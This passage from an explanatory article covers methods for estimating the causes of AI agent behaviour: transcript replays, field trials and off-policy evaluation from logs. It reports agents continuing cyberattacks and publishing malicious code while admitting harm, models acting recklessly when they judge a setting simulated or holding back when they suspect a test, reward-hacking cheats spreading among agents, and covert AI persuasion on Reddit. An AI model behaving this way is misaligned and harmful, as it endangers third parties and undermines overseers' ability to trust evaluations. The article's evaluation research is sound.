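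They wrote 16 compatible edits, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet. They then ran the model with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 of these edits, chosen at random. Each level had 25 runs of up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the replies, for a total of 225 runs per model. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

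With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with an interval from about 4% to 30%).

In every version, the researchers replaced the word "personas", which the model's own summary had used for real people, with neutral wording. Mythos 5 still attacked, so the attacks did not depend on that word turning an early guess into an established fact.

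The results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which one plain statement that the system was real stopped the original plan. The two teams used different incidents, and where they placed the text may also explain part of the difference. Anthropic's line was at the top of the latest tool result, while the institute's edits were inside a long summary of work in progress. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that operators would normally put a prohibition in the instructions rather than in a summary. The safer conclusion for anyone deploying an agent is that they can't rely on a fact somewhere in its memory to restrain it.

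Other models also showed the gap between answers and behaviour seen in Mythos 5. In the main comparison of seven models, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often continued the attack from summaries where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests another possible explanation. Asking the question edits the transcript and puts the subject of harm last in the model's context, where a reminder also worked best. The answer then shows what the model can judge when someone raises the subject, but is little evidence of whether it was considering harm while it worked. The gap also depended on the wording of the question. When the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, only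 Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because the model recognised the simulation too often for the results to be informative. That was sensible, but it limits the method, because the models analysts most want to understand may be the ones that recognise the simulation.

### What a replay leaves unsettled

An analyst has to decide where to cut the transcript, and every choice has a drawback. Mythos 5 committed to its plan at about action 67 and published the package at about action 1,400. If the analyst cuts just before publication, the context contains more than a thousand actions of the model's own misconduct, and the model may continue in the same way. If the analyst cuts at action 67 to test whether an edit would have prevented the publication, the simulator has to invent the internet's responses to the next 1,300 or so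 actions. Anthropic mostly sampled between one and 10 turns, which keeps invention to a minimum but shows only the start of what the agent would do.

Even if the analyst cuts the transcript early, a substituted model still has to continue from another model's actions. Anthropic gave several models the transcript in which Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and sampled one turn from each. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, and Mythos 5 only about 23% of the time. On the internal research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. None of these figures measures how often a model would have got into that situation itself.

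To find that out, both teams rebuilt the incidents as simulations and ran models through them from the beginning. Anthropic's version was an exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. Anthropic warns that the rates are probably too high in absolute terms, because the language model running the simulation actively elicits bad behaviour.

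The institute generated 100 new scenarios and tested eight models, this time including GPT-6 Astra, two to five times on each scenario.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
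| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that the attack wouldn't work, so it might score higher on an easier target. The models' reasons are self-reports, though, and nobody tested them by removing the obstacles. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because it reasons at such length that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs.

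However much data a reconstruction produces, it is still fake, and a model may act differently if it notices. In Anthropic's version, the model had written that something was fake in every run where it took a severely harmful action. In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted the systems as real but took the people for bots or actors. That conclusion was false and badly reasoned during the real incident, but it is true in the reconstruction. Perhaps Opus 5 would have done no harm in a real exercise, and its 31% is an artefact of an unconvincing simulation. Or it might have reached the same false conclusion on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did.

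There is some reason to fear the latter. Anthropic notes that much of its training takes place in simulations, so its models may lean towards thinking they are in one whenever they are unsure. In some flawed training tasks, Mythos 5 correctly judged that the website was fake and used this to excuse reckless acts.

### Why did the newer models do better?

Both bodies found that Claude models released after Mythos 5 misbehaved much less in the replays and reconstructions. They read the improvement differently.

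Anthropic thinks that better training is responsible, and an experiment supports this. It replayed part of Mythos 5's training with different content, starting from a version saved midway through and continuing with a wider range of tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the midway version averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the retrained version about 2.8. Anthropic had removed early versions of such tasks from Mythos 5's training, partly because it was concerned that they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake.

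Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the more recent Claude models with better alignment, because those models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of runs in the 100 scenarios. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays, but it sometimes appeared to hold back because it might be in a test.

A model may attack more freely if it suspects that the targets are fake, and less freely if it suspects that somebody is checking its alignment. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it attacked in 32%. Anthropic found that its newer models were less likely to do harm even in runs where they had concluded that the environment was fake. That is evidence against the idea that they did better only because they mistook the simulation for reality. It doesn't answer the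 institute's objection, because a model can think both that the targets are fake and that its restraint is being tested.

The retraining experiment doesn't settle the question either. It shows that training can lower the score for biased reasoning, which makes Anthropic's account plausible. But the score comes from simulated tests, and the same training may have made the model better at recognising them. Researchers could check by measuring test recognition in both versions, or by deleting the newer models' written suspicions during a replay and seeing whether the attacks return. Until someone does, the improvement is well established in tests but only probable in deployment.

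Each body also chose its own cut points, edits and graders, and each had some stake in the outcome, as the developer of the models or the host of the test. Both arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incidents. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. With that access, a reviewer could try edits the original teams didn't think of.

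### Replaying ordinary conversations

Incidents are a poor starting point for estimating how often an agent misbehaves, because they were selected for having gone wrong. Before releasing a new model, a developer can instead take a random sample of ordinary conversations, cut each one off partway, and let the new model continue it. The sample then matches the mix of situations in real use without the reweighting that a sandbox needs, as long as people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

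OpenAI does something similar to forecast misbehaviour, simulating deployment from its staff's traffic with Codex, its coding agent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite its finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic. This figure is a baseline for checking replays. If a model shows this awareness in 10% of replayed conversations but in under 1% of real ones, the invented replies are probably revealing the simulation.

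An agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation is also weak evidence that it is in one. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests for every million real tasks. If the agent mistook 0.76% of the real tasks for simulations, it would make that mistake 7,600 times. Even if it also recognised every test, nearly nine in ten of its claims to be in a simulation would be false. An agent that is reckless whenever it thinks it is in a simulation would then be reckless mostly on real tasks, which supports the institute's advice to take such behaviour seriously in tests.

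Ordinary conversations rarely contain the conditions that produced the 2026 incidents, such as an impossible task, an open connection and many hours of unsupervised work. A sample of 10,000 conversations might include none with these conditions. Developers can use such samples to estimate the rates of common faults, but to study rare ones they still have to start from the incidents themselves, or invent the conditions and risk the agent noticing that they are artificial.

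## Can the experiment be run in the real world?

In a field experiment, the analyst lets the agent act and records the world's real responses instead of inventing them, as a replay requires. The same case still can't be run twice, so the analyst randomly assigns cases to two groups and compares the groups.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a shorter refund policy makes its support agent escalate more complaints. For each new customer, the software draws a random number and loads either the long policy or the short one. The draw is independent of how angry customers are, how much money they dispute, and any confounders nobody has thought of, so on average both groups contain the same mix of customers. In Pearl's notation, P(escalate | short policy) now equals P(escalate | do(short policy)), so the difference between the two escalation rates estimates the policy's effect. This estimate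 is an average over all customers and can't establish the effect on any one complaint.

### What the analyst can still randomise

An agent's operator can randomise the agent's version, instructions and permissions, such as the largest refund it may give without asking a human. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For 17 days in August 2024, some of Alibaba's customer-service workers supervised an AI agent that handled the eligible chats, while the others went on answering every chat themselves.

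People who own a website can randomise what visiting agents find there. A shop could show half of them a notice forbidding automated purchases and count how many buy anyway. An analyst who owns neither the agent nor the site can still edit pages before they reach the agent. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) presents ABxLab, a tool that intercepts real webpages and changes a price, a rating or a line of text. The MIT Media Lab reports more than 80,000 such experiments on 17 agents in a realistic shopping environment. A real shop would still charge the original price, so the method is better suited to studying what an agent chooses than what happens next.

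Social scientists have worked under similar limits for decades. In an audit study of hiring, researchers send real employers applications that match in all but one detail, such as a name that suggests the applicant's ethnic group, and compare how often the employers reply. The researchers can't rerun a vacancy or see how an employer decides, but they control what the employer receives. An outside analyst could study a company's AI support agent in the same way, by sending it complaints that differ only in whether the customer writes in capitals.

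AI agents can also play the applicants. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes sending them to a platform as users to find out what its recommendations depend on. Each agent has a persona that governs how it reacts to content, and the researchers randomise the demographic details that the platform can see. Two human actors never behave quite alike in an interview, which weakens audits that rely on them. Copies of one persona behave differently only because of chance and what the platform shows them, so a consistent difference between copies with different demographic details must result from those details.

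### A trial on 100 websites

The largest recent trial of this kind tested a sales agent. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomised 14.8 million visitors to 100 live websites between May and September 2026. On most of the sites, 20% of visitors had no agent, 40% had Javo, a model fine-tuned on sales conversations, and 40% had an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The two agents had the same chat window, greeting, tools, instructions and filters, so only the model differed. For two months beforehand, the sites ran the measurement software without any agent, partly to check that the assignment and logging worked when there was no effect to detect. Of the 100 sites, 98 passed this check.

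Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, with a 95% interval from 5.1% to 14.9%. The interval is wide for such a large trial, probably because most visitors buy nothing and a few spend a lot. Among visitors who sent at least one message, Javo's rate of sales and other successful outcomes was 21.6% higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's. Tannenbaum's company makes Javo, and GPT-5.2 is several versions behind OpenAI's current models, so the 21.6% figure is weak evidence of how Javo would compare with those.

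Randomisation protects some of these comparisons better than others. The revenue figure covers every visitor in each group, including those who ignored the chat window. Comparing only the people who used the chat could introduce bias, because they chose to do so. This causes little bias between the two AI agents, since visitors decided whether to send a first message before either model had written anything. Javo also matched human sales staff on 20 sites, succeeding in 11.26% of conversations against their 11.20%. But the staff used each site's usual chat window, while Javo's opened with a disclosure that it was an AI. If that put off some shoppers, the two groups who went on to chat may have differed from the start.

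The meaning of a result also depends on what the control group receives. In one experiment in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), 44,000 shoppers on a retail platform asked a question before buying, and a chatbot answered two-thirds of them. The rest got an automatic reply, because the platform kept its human staff mainly for customers who had already bought something. The trial therefore compared the chatbot with almost no service, which was the right comparison for that platform but not for a shop with sales staff.

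A study on a live platform can also fall well short of a randomised trial. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They varied the agents' personality files, models and operating rules, with one agent for each setting. An agent instructed in its personality file to speak rarely averaged 9 words per message, and one built to explain things averaged 261. The files must account for most of a gap that large. Another difference is much harder to interpret. The agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted in only one forum, while the control agent, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, posted in eight. Each agent remembered its earlier sessions, so an early exchange may have shaped the whole week, and each agent's 400 or so sessions don't count as 400 independent trials. The two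 agents also started each session with different instructions. The control agent was told to follow its personality file, while the Sonnet agent was told only to engage with the platform.

### When agents compete for the same things

Even a well-run trial can give the wrong answer if one subject's treatment affects another's outcome, which statisticians call interference. Suppose 200 shoppers each use an agent to try to buy one of 100 concert tickets. Half the agents run the old version and half run a new, slightly faster one. The new version gets 60 tickets and the old one gets 40, so the new version appears to get 50% more. If the company then switches everyone to the new version, the shoppers still can't get more than 100 tickets in total.

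| Who runs the new version | Chance of a ticket with the new version | Chance with the old version | Tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50% | 100 |
| Half the shoppers | 60% | 40% | 100 |
| Everybody | 50% | – | 100 |

Switching everyone gains nothing, because there are still only 100 tickets. The new agents in the trial did well by taking tickets from the old ones. In symbols, the trial measured

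P(ticket | own agent new, half the rest new) − P(ticket | own agent old, half the rest new) = 60% − 40%

while the company needed

P(ticket | all agents new) − P(ticket | all agents old) = 50% − 50% = 0

The 20 points apply to a single shopper deciding whether to upgrade when half the others already have, but they can't be used to predict what happens when everybody upgrades. Javo's trial may contain some of the same error, because 22 of its sites rent out hotel rooms or holiday homes. If Javo persuades one visitor to book the last villa in August, a visitor in the group without an agent can no longer book it, so the gap between the groups grows by more than the owner gains.

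Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows the problem in a small market with real prices. In it, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings in four parallel markets. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus got about $2.68 more for an item when selling and paid about $2.45 less when buying. Any gain on the price for one side was a loss for the other, so the two advantages would largely cancel out if everyone had Opus.

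In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. There is no sign that Opus increased the total number of deals, though four markets are too few to settle the matter. The all-Opus market in which people really exchanged their goods produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199.

### Randomising whole markets or periods

The usual remedy is to give people who compete with each other the same version. A ticket company could use the new version in ten randomly chosen cities and the old one in ten others. Or it could choose each day's version at random in one place, which engineers call a switchback experiment.

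Both designs cost a great deal of precision. Suppose 10,000 shoppers use a marketplace each day, and about half find what they want. If the company randomises individual shoppers for 28 days, the 95% interval for the difference between versions is about ±0.4 percentage points. If it randomises days instead, it has 14 days with each version. If the success rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points, because of the weather or a rival's sale, the interval becomes

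±1.96 × 10 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ ±7.4 points

This is about 20 times as wide, and more shoppers per day would not narrow it. Halving the width would take four times as many days. Alternating versions also lets one period affect the next, since agents that empty the shelves on Monday leave less for Tuesday's version to buy. The company can discard the first hours of each period or make the periods longer, but either choice leaves less data.

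The same arithmetic applies whenever the analyst randomises groups. Alibaba's trial produced 680,676 chats from 647 workers, or about 1,052 each. Randomising workers makes sense, because somebody who supervises an AI agent in one chat may handle the next one differently. But chats by the same worker resemble one another. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

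where m is the number of chats per worker and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between workers. If ρ were only 1%, the 680,676 chats would carry about as much information as 59,000 independent ones.

Pairing similar groups recovers some of the precision. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) used ten pairs of communities of AI agents that chose which research papers to read in full. Each agent saw how many earlier agents in its community had chosen each paper. The researchers inflated the starting counts of ten papers in one community of each pair and ten different papers in the other. In all ten pairs, agents chose papers more often when their counts were inflated. If the counts had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go either way, all ten would favour the inflated papers about once in 1,000 tries. The estimate rested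 on ten numbers, one per pair, regardless of how many agents took part.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can affect one another without competing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from other agents. In 17 experiments, each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

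Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated as well, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves. If one problem is easier to cheat on than another, it will produce both more cheating teammates and more cheating among the agents who see them. The experiments with planted records avoid this confounder, because Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, up from 44% with none. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra from 17% to 58%. (The 44% is well above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the instructions for teams stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone made many agents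 cheat.)

In another experiment, even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. How far cheating spreads therefore depends on the model, so a result for one model is a poor guide to how another will behave.

In networks of 256 agents where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. Vaid planted only the first cheater in each network, so this comparison again mixes the influence of neighbours with differences between problems. Cheating was somewhat more common in networks with random links than in clustered ones (34% against 26%), but 12 networks are too few to distinguish a difference of that size from chance, even with more than 9,000 submissions.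 When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions contained a cheat. This seems to conflict with a separate experiment, in which 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. Agents may keep cheating only while they can still see the earlier work.

These sandbox experiments also matter for live trials. Suppose a developer gives half its coding agents a new instruction that stops them from inventing cheats, but all the agents share a code repository. The agents with the old instruction cheat, those with the new one copy them, and the two groups end up looking alike. The trial would then understate the benefit of the instruction, whereas competition for tickets made a useless change look valuable. Randomising whole teams, each with its own repository, would avoid the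 problem.

Causes are harder to identify in live incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents in which cheating seems to have spread through a shared message board. It cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Without a randomised record like Vaid's, nobody can tell how much of the cheating the board caused.

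### One long run and no control group

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues do without a control group. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, they advocate giving an agent one long, messy task in the real world and reading its logs closely. In their first experiment, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

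The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on writing and submitting the app. The agent spent most of the rest checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Humans intervened five times, once because the agent couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, and four times because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up. The agent's other error was inventing a phone number for Apple's reviewers.

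One success proves that such an agent can do the task with that much help, but it provides very little evidence about how often the agent would succeed. The exact 95% interval for the success rate after one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%. A single run also can't show which part of the set-up mattered, or whether another model would have done better. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the variation between runs may exceed the difference between agents. A failure would have been even harder to interpret, because the agent might have succeeded on the next attempt.

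The researchers defend the method by arguing that benchmarks also have blind spots. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can train their models on such tasks, which inflates the scores. A CAPTCHA may also stop an agent that could have done everything else. Long real tasks cost too much to repeat hundreds of times, and early warning requires knowing what is possible before it becomes common. One published app was enough to suggest that spammers could soon submit thousands, and the researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing their findings.

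This is a good defence of the method as a test of capability, but it works less well for questions about safety, which are usually about how often an agent does something or why. Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was in an evaluation, reasoning that an agent which completes a task has shown that it can, whatever it believes. They acknowledge that knowing about the evaluation matters more when the question is how a model chooses to behave, and suggest that it may explain the invented phone number. One run can't test that suggestion, but an analyst could test it with a replay, by restarting the agent at Apple's form with the sentence about the evaluation removed, letting it continue 50 times and counting the invented numbers, without sending Apple anything.

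### Consent and harm

People in a live experiment may not know they are in one, and telling them can change the result. Tannenbaum cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019) on loan renewals, in which telling customers before the conversation that they would be talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Researchers who want to know how people respond to an undisclosed agent therefore have a reason not to ask for consent.

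For *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich acted on that reason by secretly using AI accounts to post in a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Their personas included a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the importance of the topic justified it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The university stood by its approval of the study and gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated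 posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

An important question doesn't give researchers the right to deceive people who came to a forum to talk to other people, some of them about painful experiences. Milder designs are often available. Anthropic also kept the difference between models secret in Project Deal, but the participants had volunteered for an experiment, and only a market in which every agent was Opus determined who received what, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent. Even a gentle treatment can have unwanted effects, though. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) had accounts that appeared to belong to humans or bots give Reddit users symbolic awards. The awards didn't make recipients more active, and awards from bots could make them less active when described as given by lottery.

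An agent may also affect people outside the experiment. Kapoor and colleagues mention the AI Village, a long-running public project whose agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. They recommend monitoring agents while they work, since someone reading a log would find the harm only afterwards. They also kept Apple out of their two rehearsals. Live access can lead to much worse harm, as in UK AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, when agents with internet access attacked real targets.

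Nobody is allowed to run this kind of experiment on the behaviours that worry people most. To learn whether an agent deletes the wrong accounts when it no longer needs approval, a company would have to remove the approval step for a random half of its customers and accept that some would lose their data. A safer trial would keep the step, randomise something else, such as the agent's instructions, and count how many wrongful deletions the agent requests. The results may not apply to an agent working alone, which could be more or less careful than one that knows a human will check. The company could also plant decoys, such as a fake password in a real folder, and record whether the agent uses them. Decoys harm nobody, but they bring back the problem that the agent may recognise a test.

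Most operators keep the agent away from the riskiest tasks. On the financial advisory sites in Tannenbaum's trial, the agent could explain services and book consultations but couldn't recommend investments. This restriction was responsible, but it meant that 14.8 million visitors produced no evidence about how often the agent would give ruinous advice.

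## What can be concluded from logs alone?

An observational study estimates cause and effect from records in which nobody controlled or randomised the cause. It puts nobody at risk, so a company can use it for tasks that are too risky to experiment on, as long as some agent has already done them. Many companies already have the records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes software that saves an agent's steps as it runs, including intermediate decisions and tool calls that don't appear in the final answer.

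A log can show how an agent achieved a result, such as a coding agent passing a test by copying the answer from a leftover file. Why the agent did so is a causal question, which a log alone may not settle. The log of the blue and red agents in the corridor, for example, fitted two opposite answers to a causal question equally well. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that benchmarks show what an agent achieved and that "only logs reveal how and why". But to draw a causal conclusion from a log, an analyst also has to know how the choices recorded in it came about.

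### The agent's choices have known odds

Researchers who study doctors' records have to estimate how likely each patient was to receive each drug. For a software agent, the model computes the probability of each action before the agent acts. The customer-support agent in the earlier toy example had a 64% chance of looking up the order and a 20% chance of escalating. Its operator can save these probabilities, or keep the model and its exact input and recompute them later.

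Most methods for learning from logs assume that only chance and recorded information influenced the choice of action. Taufiq (2024) calls this condition "no unmeasured confounding" in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*. Certifying a digital twin from logs requires the same condition. A language model's own actions meet it if the log contains the model's whole input, which removes a large part of the usual difficulty. Each time the model samples between two actions, the result is in effect a small randomised experiment.

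Recomputed probabilities can be wrong. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, restarted coding agents partway through recorded runs, using the same model with sampling switched off. One model departed from its recorded actions in more than 90% of the restarts, and another in about half. Saving the probabilities during the original run is therefore safer. If the model reasons in writing before it acts, several lines of reasoning may lead to the same action, so the analyst may have to estimate the action's probability by rerunning the step many times and counting how often the model chooses that action. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the probabilities as unknown, because one set of logs may mix different models, prompts and versions.

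Even a complete log of the agent doesn't show why certain users brought certain tasks to it, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Estimating how another agent would have done

Suppose the company wants to know how a new support agent would have done with last month's customers. Statisticians call this problem off-policy evaluation. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

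Let x be everything the agent sees, a its action, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the customer's complaint is resolved and 0 if not. The new agent's expected success rate is

E_new[Y] = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π_new(a | x) · E[Y | x, a]

The logs came from the old agent, so the analyst multiplies and divides by the old agent's probabilities:

E_new[Y] = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π_old(a | x) · w · E[Y | x, a], where w = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

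The right-hand side is the average of w · Y over the old agent's cases, which the analyst can calculate without running the new agent. This method, called importance weighting, gives a logged case more weight if the new agent would have been more likely than the old agent to take the same action.

Say the old agent refunds half of its customers and escalates the other half, choosing at random. Refunds resolve 70% of complaints and escalations 40%, so the old agent's success rate is 55%. The new agent would refund 80% and escalate 20%. Refunded cases then get a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, escalated cases get 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the estimate is

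0.5 × 1.6 × 70% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 40% = 64%

The new agent would achieve this rate if the same kinds of customers arrive and respond to a refund the same way whichever agent offers it.

The price is precision, because uneven weights waste data. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative is

effective sample = n / (mean of w²)

Here the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36, so 10,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 7,350. The loss is modest for one decision, but most agents make many decisions in a row, and the weight for a whole run is the product of its steps' weights. If every step is like this one and the steps are independent, the mean squared weight for a run of T steps is 1.36^T.

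| Steps in each run | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 7,350 runs |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2,150 runs |
| 10 | 22 | 460 runs |
| 20 | 470 | 21 runs |
| 50 | 4.8 million | less than one run |

With 20 steps, only about 1/470 of the sample remains, and a success rate of 64% has a 95% interval of roughly ±20 percentage points. Gonuguntla's coding agents had up to 50 steps each. If an outcome depends only on the first few steps, the analyst can leave out the weights for later steps, but a coding task usually succeeds or fails at the end.

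### Why predictable agents are hard to evaluate

The weights also require overlap. If the old agent never refunds, π_old is zero for refunds, so the weight is undefined and the logs contain no information about how customers respond to them. Rare actions are nearly as bad. Suppose the old agent escalates 99% of complaints and refunds 1%, while the new one would do each half the time. The refunded cases get a weight of 50 and the mean squared weight is about 25, so after a single step 10,000 cases give an effective sample size of fewer than 400.

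An agent with sampling switched off always takes its top-ranked action, so its logs can't be used to estimate the effect of any other action in the same situation. Operators tend to have logs of this kind because most of them want a predictable agent. If the agent has never overridden a safety check, more logs of it respecting the check won't help estimate what would happen if it didn't.

The problem is worse when the agent writes free text, because a language model can phrase the same refund offer in thousands of ways. Gonuguntla points out that the old model gives a near-zero probability to most of the texts a new one would write. The analyst could sort the texts into a few kinds of action, such as "refund" and "escalate", and compute weights for those. This works only if the wording doesn't affect the outcome, but it may do so, for example when an apology calms a customer enough to drop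 the complaint.

One shortcut is to skip the weights and join two logs. To predict what happens if a stronger model takes over a coding task halfway, the analyst looks up how that model did on the same task when it worked alone. Gonuguntla tested this shortcut by actually switching models partway through recorded runs. Most of the tasks were too hard for either model, so a prediction of failure was nearly always right. In five cases, the joined logs predicted a success or the switch produced one, and the prediction was wrong in all five. After an early switch, about three-quarters of the runs diverged at the next action, so the old log described a situation that the new model never reached. Five cases are very few, and both models were small, but the rate of divergence is based on hundreds of runs.

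### Adding a prediction

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that language models differ from the usual subjects of off-policy evaluation because running a new model is cheap, while grading its output reliably is expensive. A developer can give the new support agent last month's complaints and read its replies. The only missing data are the customers' responses to those replies, which the developer could train a second model to predict.

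If the prediction is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. The doubly robust method uses the logged outcomes to correct it. Write q(x, a) for the predicted chance that action a resolves complaint x. The estimate is the average over all logged cases of

Σₐ π_new(a | x) · q(x, a) + w · (Y − q(x, a))

The first part is the predicted success rate of the new agent. The second is the prediction's error in the logged case, multiplied by the same weight as before. Suppose the model predicts that refunds resolve 80% of complaints, when the true figure is 70%, and correctly predicts that escalations resolve 40%. The first part gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. In the half of the logs with refunds, the prediction is 10 points too high on average, so the correction is 0.5 × 1.6 × (−10) = −8 points. The result is 64%, which is the new agent's true success rate.

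The method's name comes from a guarantee that, with enough data, the answer is right if either the weights or the predictions are right. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) explains this guarantee for studies of people, where the analyst has to estimate the weights. For an AI agent with recorded probabilities, the weights are already right. Good predictions then reduce the noise, because large weights add less noise when they multiply small prediction errors than when they multiply whole outcomes.

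Doubly robust estimates are still unreliable for long runs. Taufiq notes that they use ratios of the two policies' probabilities as weights, so they still vary widely when the policies are far apart. Capping the largest weights makes the estimates steadier but biased. The analyst can instead drop the weights and rely on a digital twin, a model of the world learned from the logs, but then has to show that it predicts correctly for actions the old agent rarely took.

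Importance weighting works best for short decisions with a few options, made by an agent that varies its choices. An operator who expects to need these estimates could have the agent choose at random between two acceptable replies in a small share of cases and record the probability of each reply.

### When users choose the agent

The weights correct for choices that the agent made. They do nothing about choices that users made before the agent saw anything.

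Imagine a software company whose engineers can give each task to a standard coding agent or a stronger, more expensive one. They save the stronger agent for the hard tasks.

| | Standard agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its tasks that are hard | 20% | 80% |
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 40% | 60% |
| Success overall | 80% | 67% |

The stronger agent is better at both kinds of task but looks 13 points worse. If the company had recorded the difficulty of each task, it could apply the adjustment formula from the maze. If half the tasks are hard, the formula gives a success rate of 65% for the standard agent and 77.5% for the stronger one.

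The log does not record how difficult the engineer judged a task to be. The engineer knew that the billing code had broken every time someone changed it, but typed only "fix the rounding on invoices". The log does contain rough signs of difficulty, such as file size, and adjusting for them removes some of the bias. Adjusting for the number of steps the agent took would be a mistake, because the agent influences that number. If the stronger agent succeeds partly by taking fewer wrong turns, comparing only runs of equal length would hide that advantage.

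An agent's logs can make it look safer than it is. If cautious users, who write clear limits into their instructions, prefer one agent, its logs can contain fewer accidents than another agent's even if it is no safer. An outage that moved users from one agent to the other for reasons unrelated to their tasks would help to show whether the difference comes from the agents or their users, but most logs don't contain one.

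### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

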